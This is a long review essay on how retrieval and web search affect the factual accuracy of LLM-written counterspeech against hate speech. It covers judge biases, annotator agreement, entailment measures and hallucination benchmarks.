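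The evidence given to a model that checks claims matters at least as much as the choice of model. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to reproduce the verdicts of the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, which uses six grades from "True" to "Pants on Fire". From memory, standard models reached a macro F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3. Web search helped moderately. GPT-4o reached 0.90 when given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, but each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the model mainly had to pick the right summary and copy the grade. The result shows that an existing fact-check is valuable, but it is little evidence of how well models judge claims that nobody has checked yet.

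Comparing whole replies brings in other biases. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on questions for which human preferences were available. The judges agreed with people on roughly 79% to 85% of the pairs in one popular benchmark. Some of that agreement is luck, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

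The same judges had a kappa of only 0.38 to 0.51. Part of the gap between kappa and raw agreement may come from ties, which the researchers excluded from the raw percentages. With two equally common answers, chance agreement is 50%, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Even so, reporting only "85% agreement with humans" makes a judge look better than it is.

Some judges also favour an answer because of its position in the pair. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B each repeated almost all of their verdicts when asked again, but Qwen's choices deviated from an even split between first and second place by 19 percentage points. Repeating the test in the same order would not expose this bias, so researchers can show each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie.

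The evidence on length looks contradictory. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of the same models on 50 pairs, each pairing an answer with a padded version about 2.8 times as long. A fair judge would have called every pair a tie. The score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

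| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

The likely explanation is that ordinary answers differ in quality as well as length, which can hide a judge's preference for padding. Soumik's test is smaller but isolates length better. Length bias matters here because retrieval tends to add material to a reply, and a judge that favors longer text may rate the grounded version higher even if the added facts are wrong.

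Formatting had a larger effect. On 30 pairs with identical content, two people preferred the version with formatting such as headings and bullet points 57% of the time, and four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Neither study isolated the effect of fluency, meaning how smoothly the text reads. "Beating Hateful Narratives" warns that its judge may favour fluent, machine-written text over human replies, and reports a correlation of at most 0.40 between the judge's verdicts and human scores. A preference for or against text written with retrieved evidence is therefore hard to attribute to the retrieval, because it might come from smoother sentences.

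### Human fact-checkers

Researchers test all these instruments against labels from people, who also make mistakes. *DeepFact* (2026) recruited PhD-level experts to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. On a hidden set of claims with known answers, the experts were right only 60.8% of the time.

Agreement can be much higher on easier tasks. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two trained annotators judged about 8,800 small units of AI research against the web pages involved and reached a kappa of 0.83. They spent 10 to 20 seconds on each unit, which is long enough to see whether a page contains a figure but not to find out whether the figure is right. DeepFact's experts had to judge whether difficult claims were correct, which probably explains much of the difference in agreement.

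Two people can also agree and both be wrong, so measuring agreement doesn't replace checking their labels against known answers. Even the first step, deciding whether a sentence contains a factual claim, takes practice. Metropolitansky and Larson's three annotators had an agreement of 0.44 at first (Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance) and reached 0.72 after two practice rounds.

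### Why word overlap says nothing about truth

Older studies of counterspeech mostly compared a model's reply with one written by an expert, using measures of shared words such as BLEU and ROUGE. If the expert wrote "Muslims make up 6.5% of the population of England and Wales", a reply that changes only "6.5%" to "65%" shares 10 of the 11 words, in the same order, and scores 0.91 on ROUGE-L. "About one in fifteen people there follows Islam" is correct but scores zero because it shares no words with the expert's sentence.

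An accurate statistic also lowers the score if the expert chose to answer with a question or a joke. In "Beating Hateful Narratives", retrieval lowered BLEU and ROUGE scores while human ratings of factuality rose. LLM judges are an improvement, despite their biases. In *Dynamic Knowledge Integration for Evidence-Driven Counter-Argument Generation with Large Language Models*, Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri (2025) found that their judge matched human opinions of counter-arguments better than reference-based measures did, although human opinions don't establish whether an argument is true either.

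### Four things that papers call factuality

Papers use "factuality" for at least four quantities: whether the claims in a reply are true, whether the retrieved text supports them, how much information the reply contains, and how accurate it seems to readers. A reply can do well on one and badly on another. The impressions in the table are guesses based on the British polls in which people greatly overestimated the Muslim share of the population.

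| Reply | Retrieved text | True | Supported | Information | Likely impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There were 16,938,000 Muslims in the UK in 2016" | None | No | No | One exact figure | Plausible |
| "A quarter of people in Britain are Muslim" | A propaganda page with this figure | No | Yes | One rough figure | Plausible |
| "Muslims made up 6.5% of people in England and Wales in 2021" | A report on housing | Yes | No | One exact figure | Surprisingly low |
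| "Muslims are a minority in Britain" | The census | Yes | Yes | Very little | Accurate |

Entailment scores measure support. A web-search checker comes closer to measuring truth, as long as it finds good sources. For the third quantity, the number of supported claims, Amatya and colleagues use the clearer name "detail level." Hackenburg and colleagues measured "information density," which counts all checkable claims, accurate or not.

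The human ratings in "Beating Hateful Narratives" combine several of these quantities. Raters judged whether a reply "introduces additional factual information that is accurate", so a truthful reply without any statistics scores low. Each volunteer rated 90 replies and is unlikely to have looked up every figure, so the ratings probably reflect how accurate the information seemed. Adding a precise but invented number could therefore raise a reply's score.

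### True claims that mislead

Suppose Aldmere has 150,000 residents, of whom 12,000 are migrants, and courts convicted 1,500 residents of theft last year, including 120 migrants. A hostile post might mention only the 120 migrants. That claim is accurate and the court records entail it, so it gets the highest score for support. But the post omits that 1% of migrants were convicted, the same share as among other residents.

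A text that defends migrants can mislead with the same records. The claim "92% of the people convicted of theft were not migrants" is true, but 92% of residents are not migrants, so we would expect the same figure if migrants stole as often as everyone else. Without that comparison, the claim sounds like evidence that migrants steal less. The reader needs the comparison group in both cases, but no single claim in the text has to mention it.

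Fact-checkers are familiar with claims that hold only for selected data. *Selecting Data to Clean for Fact Checking* (2019) gives the example of a claim that crime is rising, which may be true only for the period somebody chose. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports that 20.4% of 214,646 fact-checked claims were classified as cherry-picking and 3.4% as misleading statistics. Fact-checkers pick suspicious claims to examine, so the shares in ordinary text are probably lower.

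Splitting a text into claims can make it harder to see when true statements are arranged to mislead. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) had GPT-4o mini rearrange accurate summaries of books and television episodes so that the events appeared in a false order. The individual statements are all still true, but in one example a woman's outing with another man appears to provoke her partner's violence, although the violence came first.

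The researchers then measured how often each method scored the accurate summary above the misleading one. Guessing would achieve 50%. FActScore, which checks facts one at a time, achieved 50.5%, and GPT-4o mini, which read the whole text, achieved only 64.2%. Newer models may do better, and a false order of events is only one way to mislead. But a method that doesn't check how claims fit together can't detect a missing comparison either.

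Some tools look for omissions directly. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) presents OmiGraph, a misinformation detector. The omissions it finds fall into eight types, including "Comparative Omission", the exclusion of comparative data, which is the right category for the 120 thefts. However, the researchers derived the types from omissions the detector had already found, so the list doesn't show how many it missed. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) examines news previews that are factually correct but mislead by leaving out something critical, and notes that most fact-checking research does not address this.

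Language models don't yet give reliable general verdicts on whether a claim is misleading. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini rated claims that PolitiFact had already judged. At the researchers' chosen cut-off, it flagged 92% of the false or mostly false claims as misleading, but also 48% of the true or mostly true ones. In tests on *RCMN* (2026), a benchmark of misleading public messages, models could often tell how readers would interpret a message, but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled them when the answer depended on missing information.

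So the standard measures of support miss claims that give a true figure without its comparison group, and the newer tools have not been shown to catch them reliably. *SoK* treats this as a limit of formal checking, because the misleading part is what the reader infers, not what the sentence states. A narrower check might be more practical. For every count or percentage about a group, a program could identify which other figure a reader needs to interpret it, search for that figure, and flag the claim if the text leaves it out. For the Aldmere claim, it would have to find the number of migrants, the town's total population and the total number of convictions. Somebody would still have to decide which comparison is fair, since thieves are often young and the migrants may be younger than their neighbours.

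## What tests of grounded counterspeech found

Retrieval makes counterspeech more informative, and raters usually prefer the result. There is much less evidence that it reduces unsupported claims, because few researchers counted them. F2RL's human ratings come fairly close to such a count because the raters could search the web. These ratings rose by about 0.6 points out of 5 with retrieved evidence.

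### The UN and EU system

*Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* describes one of the largest tests, in which four fairly small models (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Command R7B) replied to 5,003 hateful messages from Multi-Target CONAN. Each model answered every message once without documents and three times with documents, using a different search method each time, for a total of about 80,000 replies.

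To produce a grounded reply, the model summarised each of the three retrieved paragraphs in two sentences, then replied in at most two sentences. An LLM judge compared each grounded reply with one the same model wrote without documents. In the first version of the paper, from October 2025, the judge preferred the grounded reply in the following shares of comparisons.

| Model | BM25 (keyword search) | Sentence-BERT (embedding search) | BGE-M3 (embedding search) |
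|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 79% | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 62% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 56% | 71% |
| Command R7B | 50% | 52% | 62% |

The judge's instructions favoured grounded replies. They put factual accuracy first but also treated more well-chosen facts as better, and retrieval adds facts. The judge did not see the documents, so it could check a figure only against what it had learned in training.

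The differences between search methods are more informative, because the models had the same instructions with every method. All four models did best with BGE-M3 and worst with BM25. Better passages therefore seem to improve the replies, at least as the judge rated them.

The judge also preferred GPT-4o mini's grounded replies to the original replies in Multi-Target CONAN 99.5% of the time. Trained reviewers had corrected the originals, but these replies are short and rarely contain statistics, so a judge that counts facts will nearly always reject them.

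The prompts for grounded and ungrounded replies differed in their instructions as well as their documents. The ungrounded prompt required concise, respectful and persuasive replies but did not require facts, while the grounded prompt included an instruction that models "MUST use" the evidence. Some of the gain may come from that instruction. Testing models that were told to use facts but given no documents would have separated the effect of the instruction from that of the documents.

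One published example shows what the documents can add. A message claims that Jews control Hollywood because they can get films banned. Both of GPT-4o mini's replies object to blaming a whole group for what some people do. The ungrounded reply then celebrates "the rich tapestry of talent in Hollywood", while the grounded one compares the accusation to *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a notorious forgery about a Jewish plot to rule the world. The comparison is apt and the history is real, but neither reply addresses the claim about banned films.

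Grounding costs little. The researchers estimate that 5,003 replies from GPT-4o mini cost $1.22 with one search method and $0.16 without documents. Most of the extra cost comes from summarising three paragraphs for every reply.

### What the factuality ratings mean

Twenty-six volunteers, most of them European and highly educated, rated nine replies to each of 10 messages. Each of the four models wrote two of the replies, one with documents and one without, and the ninth came from Multi-Target CONAN. GPT-4o mini's average factuality rating rose from 1.91 to 2.41 out of 3 with documents, and the other three models gained about 0.4. The CONAN replies averaged about 1.4.

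These ratings mostly reflect how many apparently correct facts a reply adds. In the examples given to the raters, a reply with no new information scores 1, one with a single correct fact scores 2, and one with several scores 3. GPT-4o mini's replies therefore went from about one fact each to somewhere between one and several. The rating could rise this way even if the share of false claims stayed the same.

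The example of a reply scored 2 is "Studies show that immigrants often take jobs that citizens don't want, like farm labor," which cites no study. The example scored 3 has the claim that immigrants make up 17% of the American healthcare workforce, also without a source.

The first version of the paper had the same ratings under different headings. GPT-4o mini's "factuality" in that version was 2.73 without documents and 2.75 with them, and the other three models' scores stayed the same or fell slightly. The rating that rose to 2.41 was labelled "cogency". The paper still concluded that grounded replies did better on all four measures, "especially in Factuality, Cogency and Effectiveness".

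In the revised version, from November 2026, the numbers previously listed under cogency appear under factuality, and the other headings have moved too. The new headings are probably right, because under the old ones the CONAN replies would score 2.28 for factuality, too high for replies that contain so few facts.

The rating guide in the appendix seems to swap the descriptions of the two scales. It describes the factuality scores in terms of sound arguments and the cogency scores in terms of correct new information, although the examples match the headings. If the volunteers saw the guide in this form, some may have rated arguments when they meant to rate facts.

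With only 10 messages, one or two unusually good or bad sets of passages could also have changed the averages noticeably.

### What the entailment scores leave open

The researchers also used an entailment classifier to compare the grounded replies with the evidence. The contradiction score was at most about 0.15, and the neutral score ranged from about 0.56 to 0.79, depending on the model and the search method. The models therefore seldom contradicted the evidence, but most of what they wrote didn't follow from it either.

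The revised paper cautions that neutral text may still be unsupported. The Hollywood reply's call for "a more nuanced understanding" is neutral because no UN report could entail it. If the model had invented a claim that Jews own 4% of film studios, that would be neutral too, provided the passages contained nothing on the subject. A neutral score of 0.7 could therefore come from replies full of either harmless appeals or invented statistics.

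The first version included only a general warning that models might still produce "partially hallucinated" text, especially from noisy or ambiguous evidence. The more specific caution matters because readers can easily mistake a low contradiction score for a low rate of hallucination.

The entailment scores also have no baseline. The researchers did not score the ungrounded replies because those had no evidence, so we can't tell from these results whether retrieval reduced the share of unsupported text. They could have scored each ungrounded reply against the passages the system had found for the same message.

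Word overlap is a simpler measure that gives some idea of how much the models used their evidence. In a sample of 80 messages, 43% to 49% of the words in the replies also appeared in the summaries, depending on whether the passages came from the UN, the EU or both. This measure tends to overstate grounding because it counts words such as "the" and "rights".

The same sample suggests that a few good documents can be enough. The system used at least one EU document for each of the 10 anti-Muslim messages, although the collection has only 11 EU documents in its "Muslims" category. For each of the 10 messages against women, it used only UN documents.

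### Ratings by members of targeted groups

The volunteers also marked whether each reply was "effective", meaning likely to change somebody's mind. The revised paper reports these answers separately for raters who belong to targeted groups and for the other raters.

| Model | Targeted groups, no documents | Targeted groups, with documents | Other raters, no documents | Other raters, with documents |
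|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 71% | 71% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 75% | 78% | 78% |
| Command R7B | 43% | 64% | 53% | 70% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 61% | 46% | 58% |

On average, members of targeted groups found 49% of the replies written without documents effective, while other raters found 62% effective. With documents, the figures were 68% and 72%, so the gap shrank from 13 percentage points to 4. People targeted by hate speech may have less patience with vague encouragement, and documents give a model something more specific to write.

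The paper's results for the other ratings conflict. In a statistical model in the appendix, members of targeted groups gave lower factuality ratings (by 0.29 points), but in a table in the same appendix, they gave higher ones. The table's column headings are probably reversed. The table's averages match the overall ratings only if 8 of the 26 raters belonged to targeted groups, while the effectiveness figures match the overall results only if 18 did.

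If the headings are reversed, members of targeted groups rated GPT-4o mini's factuality at 1.77 without documents and 2.29 with them, while the other raters gave it 2.22 and 2.68. In that case, the ratings rose by a similar amount in both groups but started lower among members of targeted groups.

The figure of 18 also suggests that the researchers counted anyone who belonged to any of the targeted groups. A non-Muslim woman rating a reply about Muslims would then count as a member of a targeted group. This makes the results weak evidence of how Muslims rate replies that defend Muslims. The gap in the quality ratings was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for differences between replies, messages and raters.

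### Systems scored by language models

Wilk et al. report the most impressive result, an average factuality score of 0.915 for their web-search system, compared with 0.741, 0.701 and 0.69 for three competing methods. The score comes from a measure based on a language model. Such measures can give high scores to replies that merely look factual or contain a lot of information, so the result does not mean that 91.5% of the system's claims were true.

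The comparison is also between whole systems, which may differ in their prompts and models as well as their sources, so the lead of 0.17 to 0.23 is only indirect evidence that web search helps. A better test is to remove only the search, as was done with FIRE.

*Beating Hateful Narratives* compared its replies with 1,697 that Wilk et al. had published. An LLM judge preferred the UN and EU system in 57% of the pairs, and the two systems tied on messages about Jews. In the first version of the paper, the judge's prompt listed readability, empathy, friendly language and brevity as criteria. The revised prompt also requires a reply to be factual. The result doesn't contradict the 0.915, since a judge prompted to favor a friendly two-sentence comment may well choose the less informative reply.

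The 2025 multilingual counterspeech competition gave every team the same five background sentences for each message. The teams' methods ranged from using small, cheap models to training on pairs of better and worse replies. Because everyone had the same evidence, the competition was a good test of how well different methods use it. The competition could not properly test whether evidence reduces invented claims, because that would have required some replies written without evidence.

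In the entry by Preciado Márquez and colleagues, word overlap and an LLM judge favoured different systems, and neither measure would reliably detect a changed number.

The UN and EU system later beat Daniel Russo's entry in 114 of 124 comparisons. Russo's system also had retrieved knowledge, so this result compares how two grounded systems write. The comparisons included several replies to the same message, so they provide less evidence than 124 independent comparisons would.

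### Asking for facts without supplying documents

Lisker et al. (2025), in *Debunking with Dialogue?*, tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral on comments that promote conspiracy theories. They gave the models structured prompts based on strategies from psychological research. One strategy was to answer with facts but, as Martone and colleagues point out, the models received no documents to take them from.

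The models often invented facts, sources or figures. Their replies were also generic and repetitive, and focused too much on the fears of the people they were answering. Lisker et al. conclude that relying on prompts alone is problematic in practice.

This is close to the condition missing from the UN and EU test. It suggests that a model told to use facts can fill a reply with checkable statements even when it has nothing to support them. Raters who only counted plausible facts might have rated such replies highly.

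The finding seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments of Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which GPT-4 Turbo made hardly any errors without being given documents. This may be because many of those conspiracy theories were famous, while the comments used by Lisker et al. may have involved more obscure claims. Two of the three models Lisker et al. tested were also open models, which probably had less factual knowledge than GPT-4 Turbo. Only 17 of the comments, or 11%, contained hate speech, so the results may not carry over to replies about social groups.

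### What experts changed

Martone and colleagues tested drafts under unusually good conditions, because they had matched fact-checks and NGO material to the 108 hateful messages by hand. GPT-4o mini wrote three replies to each message, one from the fact-check, one from the NGO material and one from both, with instructions to refer only to the supplied material. Preparing the guidelines, documents and messages took about five months of one person's work.

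Eleven fact-checkers and 12 NGO workers, from seven organisations in four countries, then edited the 324 replies. They checked the information against the documents for accuracy and relevance, marked the passages that supported it, and improved the style where necessary. The editing took 44 hours, or about eight minutes per reply.

The experts left 40% of the replies unchanged. Their edits to the other 60% covered style, clarity and tone as well as facts, so an edited reply did not necessarily contain a factual error.

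| Documents | Editors | Replies | Share changed | Editing score of changed replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks | Fact-checkers | 108 | 45% | 0.47 |
| NGO reports | NGO workers | 108 | 73% | 0.36 |
| Both | Fact-checkers | 32 | 44% | 0.29 |
| Both | NGO workers | 76 | 68% | 0.35 |

The editing score is the number of words that the expert added, deleted, replaced or moved, divided by the length of the edited reply. At scores above about 0.4, editing takes as much effort as writing a new reply. So when fact-checkers did change a reply based on a fact-check, they tended to rewrite it.

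The score doesn't reflect how serious a correction is. If an expert changes "65%" to "6.5%" in a 25-word reply, the score is 0.04. If the expert deletes "It's important to recognize that" from the start of a reply and leaves 25 words, the score is 0.20.

Most of the documented changes concern style. In replies based on fact-checks, experts most often removed the words "claim" and "false", apparently because the model kept writing that "the claim … is false". In replies based on NGO reports, they most often removed "important" and "recognize". GPT-4o mini's grounded reply about Hollywood also begins with "It's important to recognize", so supplying documents evidently doesn't stop models from using such phrases.

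The experts also broke up long sentences. The drafts had a reading level of 17 to 20 years of American schooling, far too high for a comment on social media. Editing lowered it to between 16 and 18 years, roughly the level of a university graduate.

NGO workers changed 71% of the replies they saw, and fact-checkers changed 45%. This also points to style, because we would expect fact-checkers to change the most replies if false claims had been the main problem. The gap was nearly as large for replies based on both kinds of documents, where the two professions worked from the same guidelines. NGO workers probably had firmer views on how a reply should sound.

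Martone and colleagues do not report how many edits corrected a factual error. In their one detailed example, the reply about Obama's remarks on immigration, the fact-checker added the date of the remarks and deleted a closing sentence about immigrants' contributions to society.

The date adds useful context, but the draft was not false without it. The researchers attribute the deletion to the fact-checkers' guidelines, which call for neutral language. But the passages the expert marked don't mention immigrants' contributions, so the deletion also removed an unsupported statement. Someone would have to read each edit alongside the documents to separate factual corrections from changes of style.

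A few fact-checkers could sort the edits into false claims, claims that go further than the source, missing context and style. This would be manageable because the researchers have published the drafts, the edited versions and the supporting documents, and only about 194 replies changed. It would give a much better estimate of the error rate of grounded counterspeech than the ratings do. The fact-checkers would also need to check some of the unchanged replies, because only one expert had looked at each.

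A second test suggests that the editing helped. Six volunteers made 99 comparisons between drafts and edited versions of the most heavily edited replies. They chose the edited version 68 times for following the guidelines, 64 times for more precise and complete information, and 63 times for sounding natural. Pairs of volunteers agreed only 57% of the time, and their agreement on naturalness was no better than chance. The preference for more precise information suggests that some edits improved the content, but the volunteers did not check whether the drafts had been wrong.

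These results apply to a model from July 2024 that received documents already known to be relevant. A newer model would probably write better drafts, but an automatic search would sometimes supply worse documents.

### Whether readers are moved

The volunteers in *Beating Hateful Narratives* were asked whether a reply could change the opinion of the person who wrote the hateful message, and they judged 56% of all the replies effective. Such ratings are predictions about other people, and this one seems optimistic because the replies were only two sentences long and came from a stranger.

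Martone and colleagues asked crowdworkers a more realistic question: how well would a reply discourage an undecided bystander from agreeing with the hateful claim? Replies based on both fact-checks and NGO documents scored highest. The researchers conclude that this combination did significantly better than fact-checks alone, but the significance test they report compares it with the replies based on NGO documents, so its advantage over fact-checks may be due to chance.

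In the pilot survey, the five participants saw some replies that defended the group but did not address the false claim in the hateful message. They wrongly took the lack of contrary evidence to mean that the claim was true. The participants were four PhD students and a researcher, so less careful readers could easily make the same mistake.

Five people are too few to show how common this is, but it is a problem for systems that leave out facts when the search finds nothing. Their replies avoid inventing statistics, but readers may take the lack of facts as an admission that the hateful message is right. A better reply might point out that the message gives no source for its figure, which is usually true and can be checked.

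*Beating Hateful Narratives* reports that generated replies could backfire in a field experiment by Bär and colleagues. High ratings from volunteers therefore don't show that a system is ready to post by itself. The finding doesn't settle whether retrieved facts make a reply more or less likely to backfire.

The experiments on conversations with AI are more encouraging. In Rabb and colleagues' experiment, discussing an antisemitic conspiracy theory with Claude reduced participants' confidence in the theory. But the participants had agreed to a conversation, and the model could respond to their own reasons for believing it. Someone who receives an unrequested public correction is in a very different position, and bystanders may read the correction for only a few seconds.

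Researchers could isolate the effect of sourced facts by randomly assigning people to see a hateful post alone, with a general reply, with a factual reply, or with the same factual reply and a link to its source. They could then measure attitudes towards the group the post attacks, both immediately and some weeks later. They could also test how much damage an invented statistic does by showing people a reply with a false figure, followed by a correction, although they would have to tell participants the truth afterwards.

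The main studies measured quite different things, so their results can't be combined into one estimate of how much retrieval helps.

| Study | Design | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beating Hateful Narratives*, human ratings | Four models with and without UN and EU documents; 26 raters, 10 messages | Correct facts added, from 1 to 3 | GPT-4o mini rose from 1.91 to 2.41 |
| *Beating Hateful Narratives*, entailment | Grounded replies compared with their evidence | Classifier scores | Contradiction at most about 0.15; neutral about 0.56 to 0.79 |
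| Wilk et al. | Web search and a second source, against three other methods | Factuality score based on a language model | 0.915, against 0.69 to 0.741 |
| Multilingual competition (2025) | Same five background sentences for every team | Word overlap and an LLM judge | The two measures favoured different systems |
| Lisker et al. | Three models prompted without documents | Assessment of the replies | Frequent invented facts, sources or figures |
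| Martone and colleagues | 324 replies written from hand-matched documents; 23 expert editors | Share of replies changed | 60% changed, with no separate count of factual corrections |
| Bär and colleagues | Field experiment with generated replies | Effect in real use | Replies could backfire |

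## How often current models err with documents or web search

Most of the counterspeech tests used small models or models from 2024, and few counted false claims. Researchers and developers have counted errors in stronger models, but mainly when the models summarise documents, answer factual questions or explain the news. On ordinary factual requests, the best models with web search now get at most a few percent of their claims wrong. None of the tests in this section counted errors in arguments about social groups.

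### Writing from a supplied document

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, resembles the last step of a grounded system. Each prompt contains a document, a request (often for a summary) and an instruction to use only the document. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the benchmark has 1,719 prompts, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words). The documents cover subjects such as finance, medicine and law.

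Under the scoring rules, a response passes only if every claim in it follows from the prompt or needs no support, so one unsupported claim fails even a long summary. A response also fails if it is too vague to answer the request, such as a reply that says only that wind energy is clean and renewable but has some challenges. A counterspeech test with this rule against vagueness would penalise replies that avoid errors by claiming almost nothing.

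*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports how often responses from 15 models passed a test of keeping to a document. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first at 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%, GPT-5.1 50.0% and OpenAI's o3 36.2%. Newer models sometimes did worse than older ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored far below GPT-5.

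The judges were too unreliable to establish that even the best model adds something unsupported to a quarter of its responses. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judged every response, and the researchers averaged their verdicts. The researchers also tested both judges on 320 responses that people had labelled. The published accuracy figures imply that 68 of these responses contained an unsupported claim.

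| Judge | Bad responses caught | Good responses wrongly failed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 | 72% |
| A judge that passes everything | 0 of 68 | 0 of 252 | 79% |

If the judges made the same mistakes throughout the benchmark, a model that never added an unsupported claim would score only about 78%, so the leading models may be much closer to perfect than their scores suggest. By the same calculation, a model that added an unsupported claim to every response would still score about 42%. o3 scored less than that, so either the judges were harder on o3 or many of its responses did not answer the request. The scores are useful for ranking models, but we can't convert them into error rates.

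Changing the judges can also move the scores a lot. The first version of the benchmark used the same prompts but three older judges, and Gemini 2.0 Flash led it with 83.6%, higher than any newer model scored under the new judges.

The scores also apply to long responses. A two-sentence reply to a hateful post contains fewer claims, so it should fail less often.

### Answering with web search

FACTS Search, from the same set of benchmarks, has 1,884 questions, and every model uses the same search engine. Most of the questions take several steps. One requires adding the birth years of three boxers identified only by their nationalities and the Olympics they competed in. An LLM judge compares each answer with the known correct answer.

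| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 11.8% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 14.5% |
| Grok 4 | 75.3% | 19.3% | 5.4% | 20.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.2% | 9.9% | 16.9% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 62.4% | 24.6% | 13.0% | 28.3% |

These error rates are high because the researchers chose hard questions. They removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and for one part of the test they also removed those it could answer with an ordinary web search. Looking up the Muslim population of England and Wales is much easier than identifying three boxers. The scores are also a year old, and newer models probably do better.

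OpenAI tested the effect of web search more directly by giving the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same kinds of prompts with and without web access. The figures below come from two charts OpenAI published with the model in August 2025, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Prompts | Error rate without search | Error rate with search |
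|---|---|---|
| Questions about concepts (LongFact-Concepts) | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Questions about particular things (LongFact-Objects) | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Biographies (FActScore) | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Search cut the error rate by 73% for biographies but by only 36% for concepts. The model probably already knew the concepts well, whereas details of individual lives appear in fewer documents. Many statistics about social groups also appear in few documents, so search should help more with them than with general knowledge.

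Models made more errors in real conversations than on these prompts. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares four models on requests like those ChatGPT users make.

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
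| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The reasoning version of GPT-5 made about 7.5 claims per response and roughly one wrong claim in every three responses. Only one response in 21 contained a major error, so most of its mistakes were minor. But a mistake that is minor in a long answer about travel or cooking could ruin a two-sentence reply to a hateful post.

By December 2025 the rates were lower still. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) puts the hallucination rate of GPT-5.2's reasoning version, with search, below 1% in each of five areas, including law, academic essays and news. The grader was a language model with web access. It probably catches ordinary mistakes well, but because it searches the same web as the model it is grading, it may accept the same false page.

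OpenAI's reports from 2026 mostly describe improvements over earlier models on difficult prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on each of three sets of prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had reported an error, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged.

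The measured improvement depends a lot on which older model is the baseline. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported only slightly fewer errors for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 on user-flagged conversations. The 60% reduction compares a later version of Sol with the fast Instant model. OpenAI also warns that error rates on such difficult prompts do not show how often its models err in ordinary use. Error rates are clearly falling, but these reports don't show how much of the improvement comes from better use of search.

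Longer answers can offset some of the gains in the accuracy of individual claims. According to the newsletter karozieminski, OpenAI reported that the accuracy of individual claims improved by 23% from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but the share of answers with no mistakes improved by only 3%, because GPT-5.5 put more facts into each answer. For example, if answers contain 10 claims and each claim has a 4% chance of being wrong, about a third of answers contain an error. Cutting that chance to 3.1% while increasing the number of claims to 13 leaves the share of answers with an error almost unchanged.

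In the persuasion experiments, the most persuasive models also tended to make the most claims. A new model with half the error rate per claim could therefore still make more errors per reply if it made more than twice as many claims.

### Questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran one of the largest independent tests, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Public broadcasters (22 of them, in 18 countries) tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* reports that professional journalists assessed more than 3,000 responses.

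The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the responses. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%. According to Library Learning Space, 20% contained major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its responses, mainly because of its sourcing. If each assistant gave a quarter of the responses, the other three would average about 35%.

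These figures can be consistent with an error rate below 1% for news, because the two tests measured different things. OpenAI's rate is probably the share of claims that were wrong, while the broadcasters counted responses that had problems. An answer with eight claims, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, contains an error about 8% of the time. The journalists also looked for problems that a fact-checking program would not count, such as a missing source. They tested assistants from several companies, before GPT-5.2 existed.

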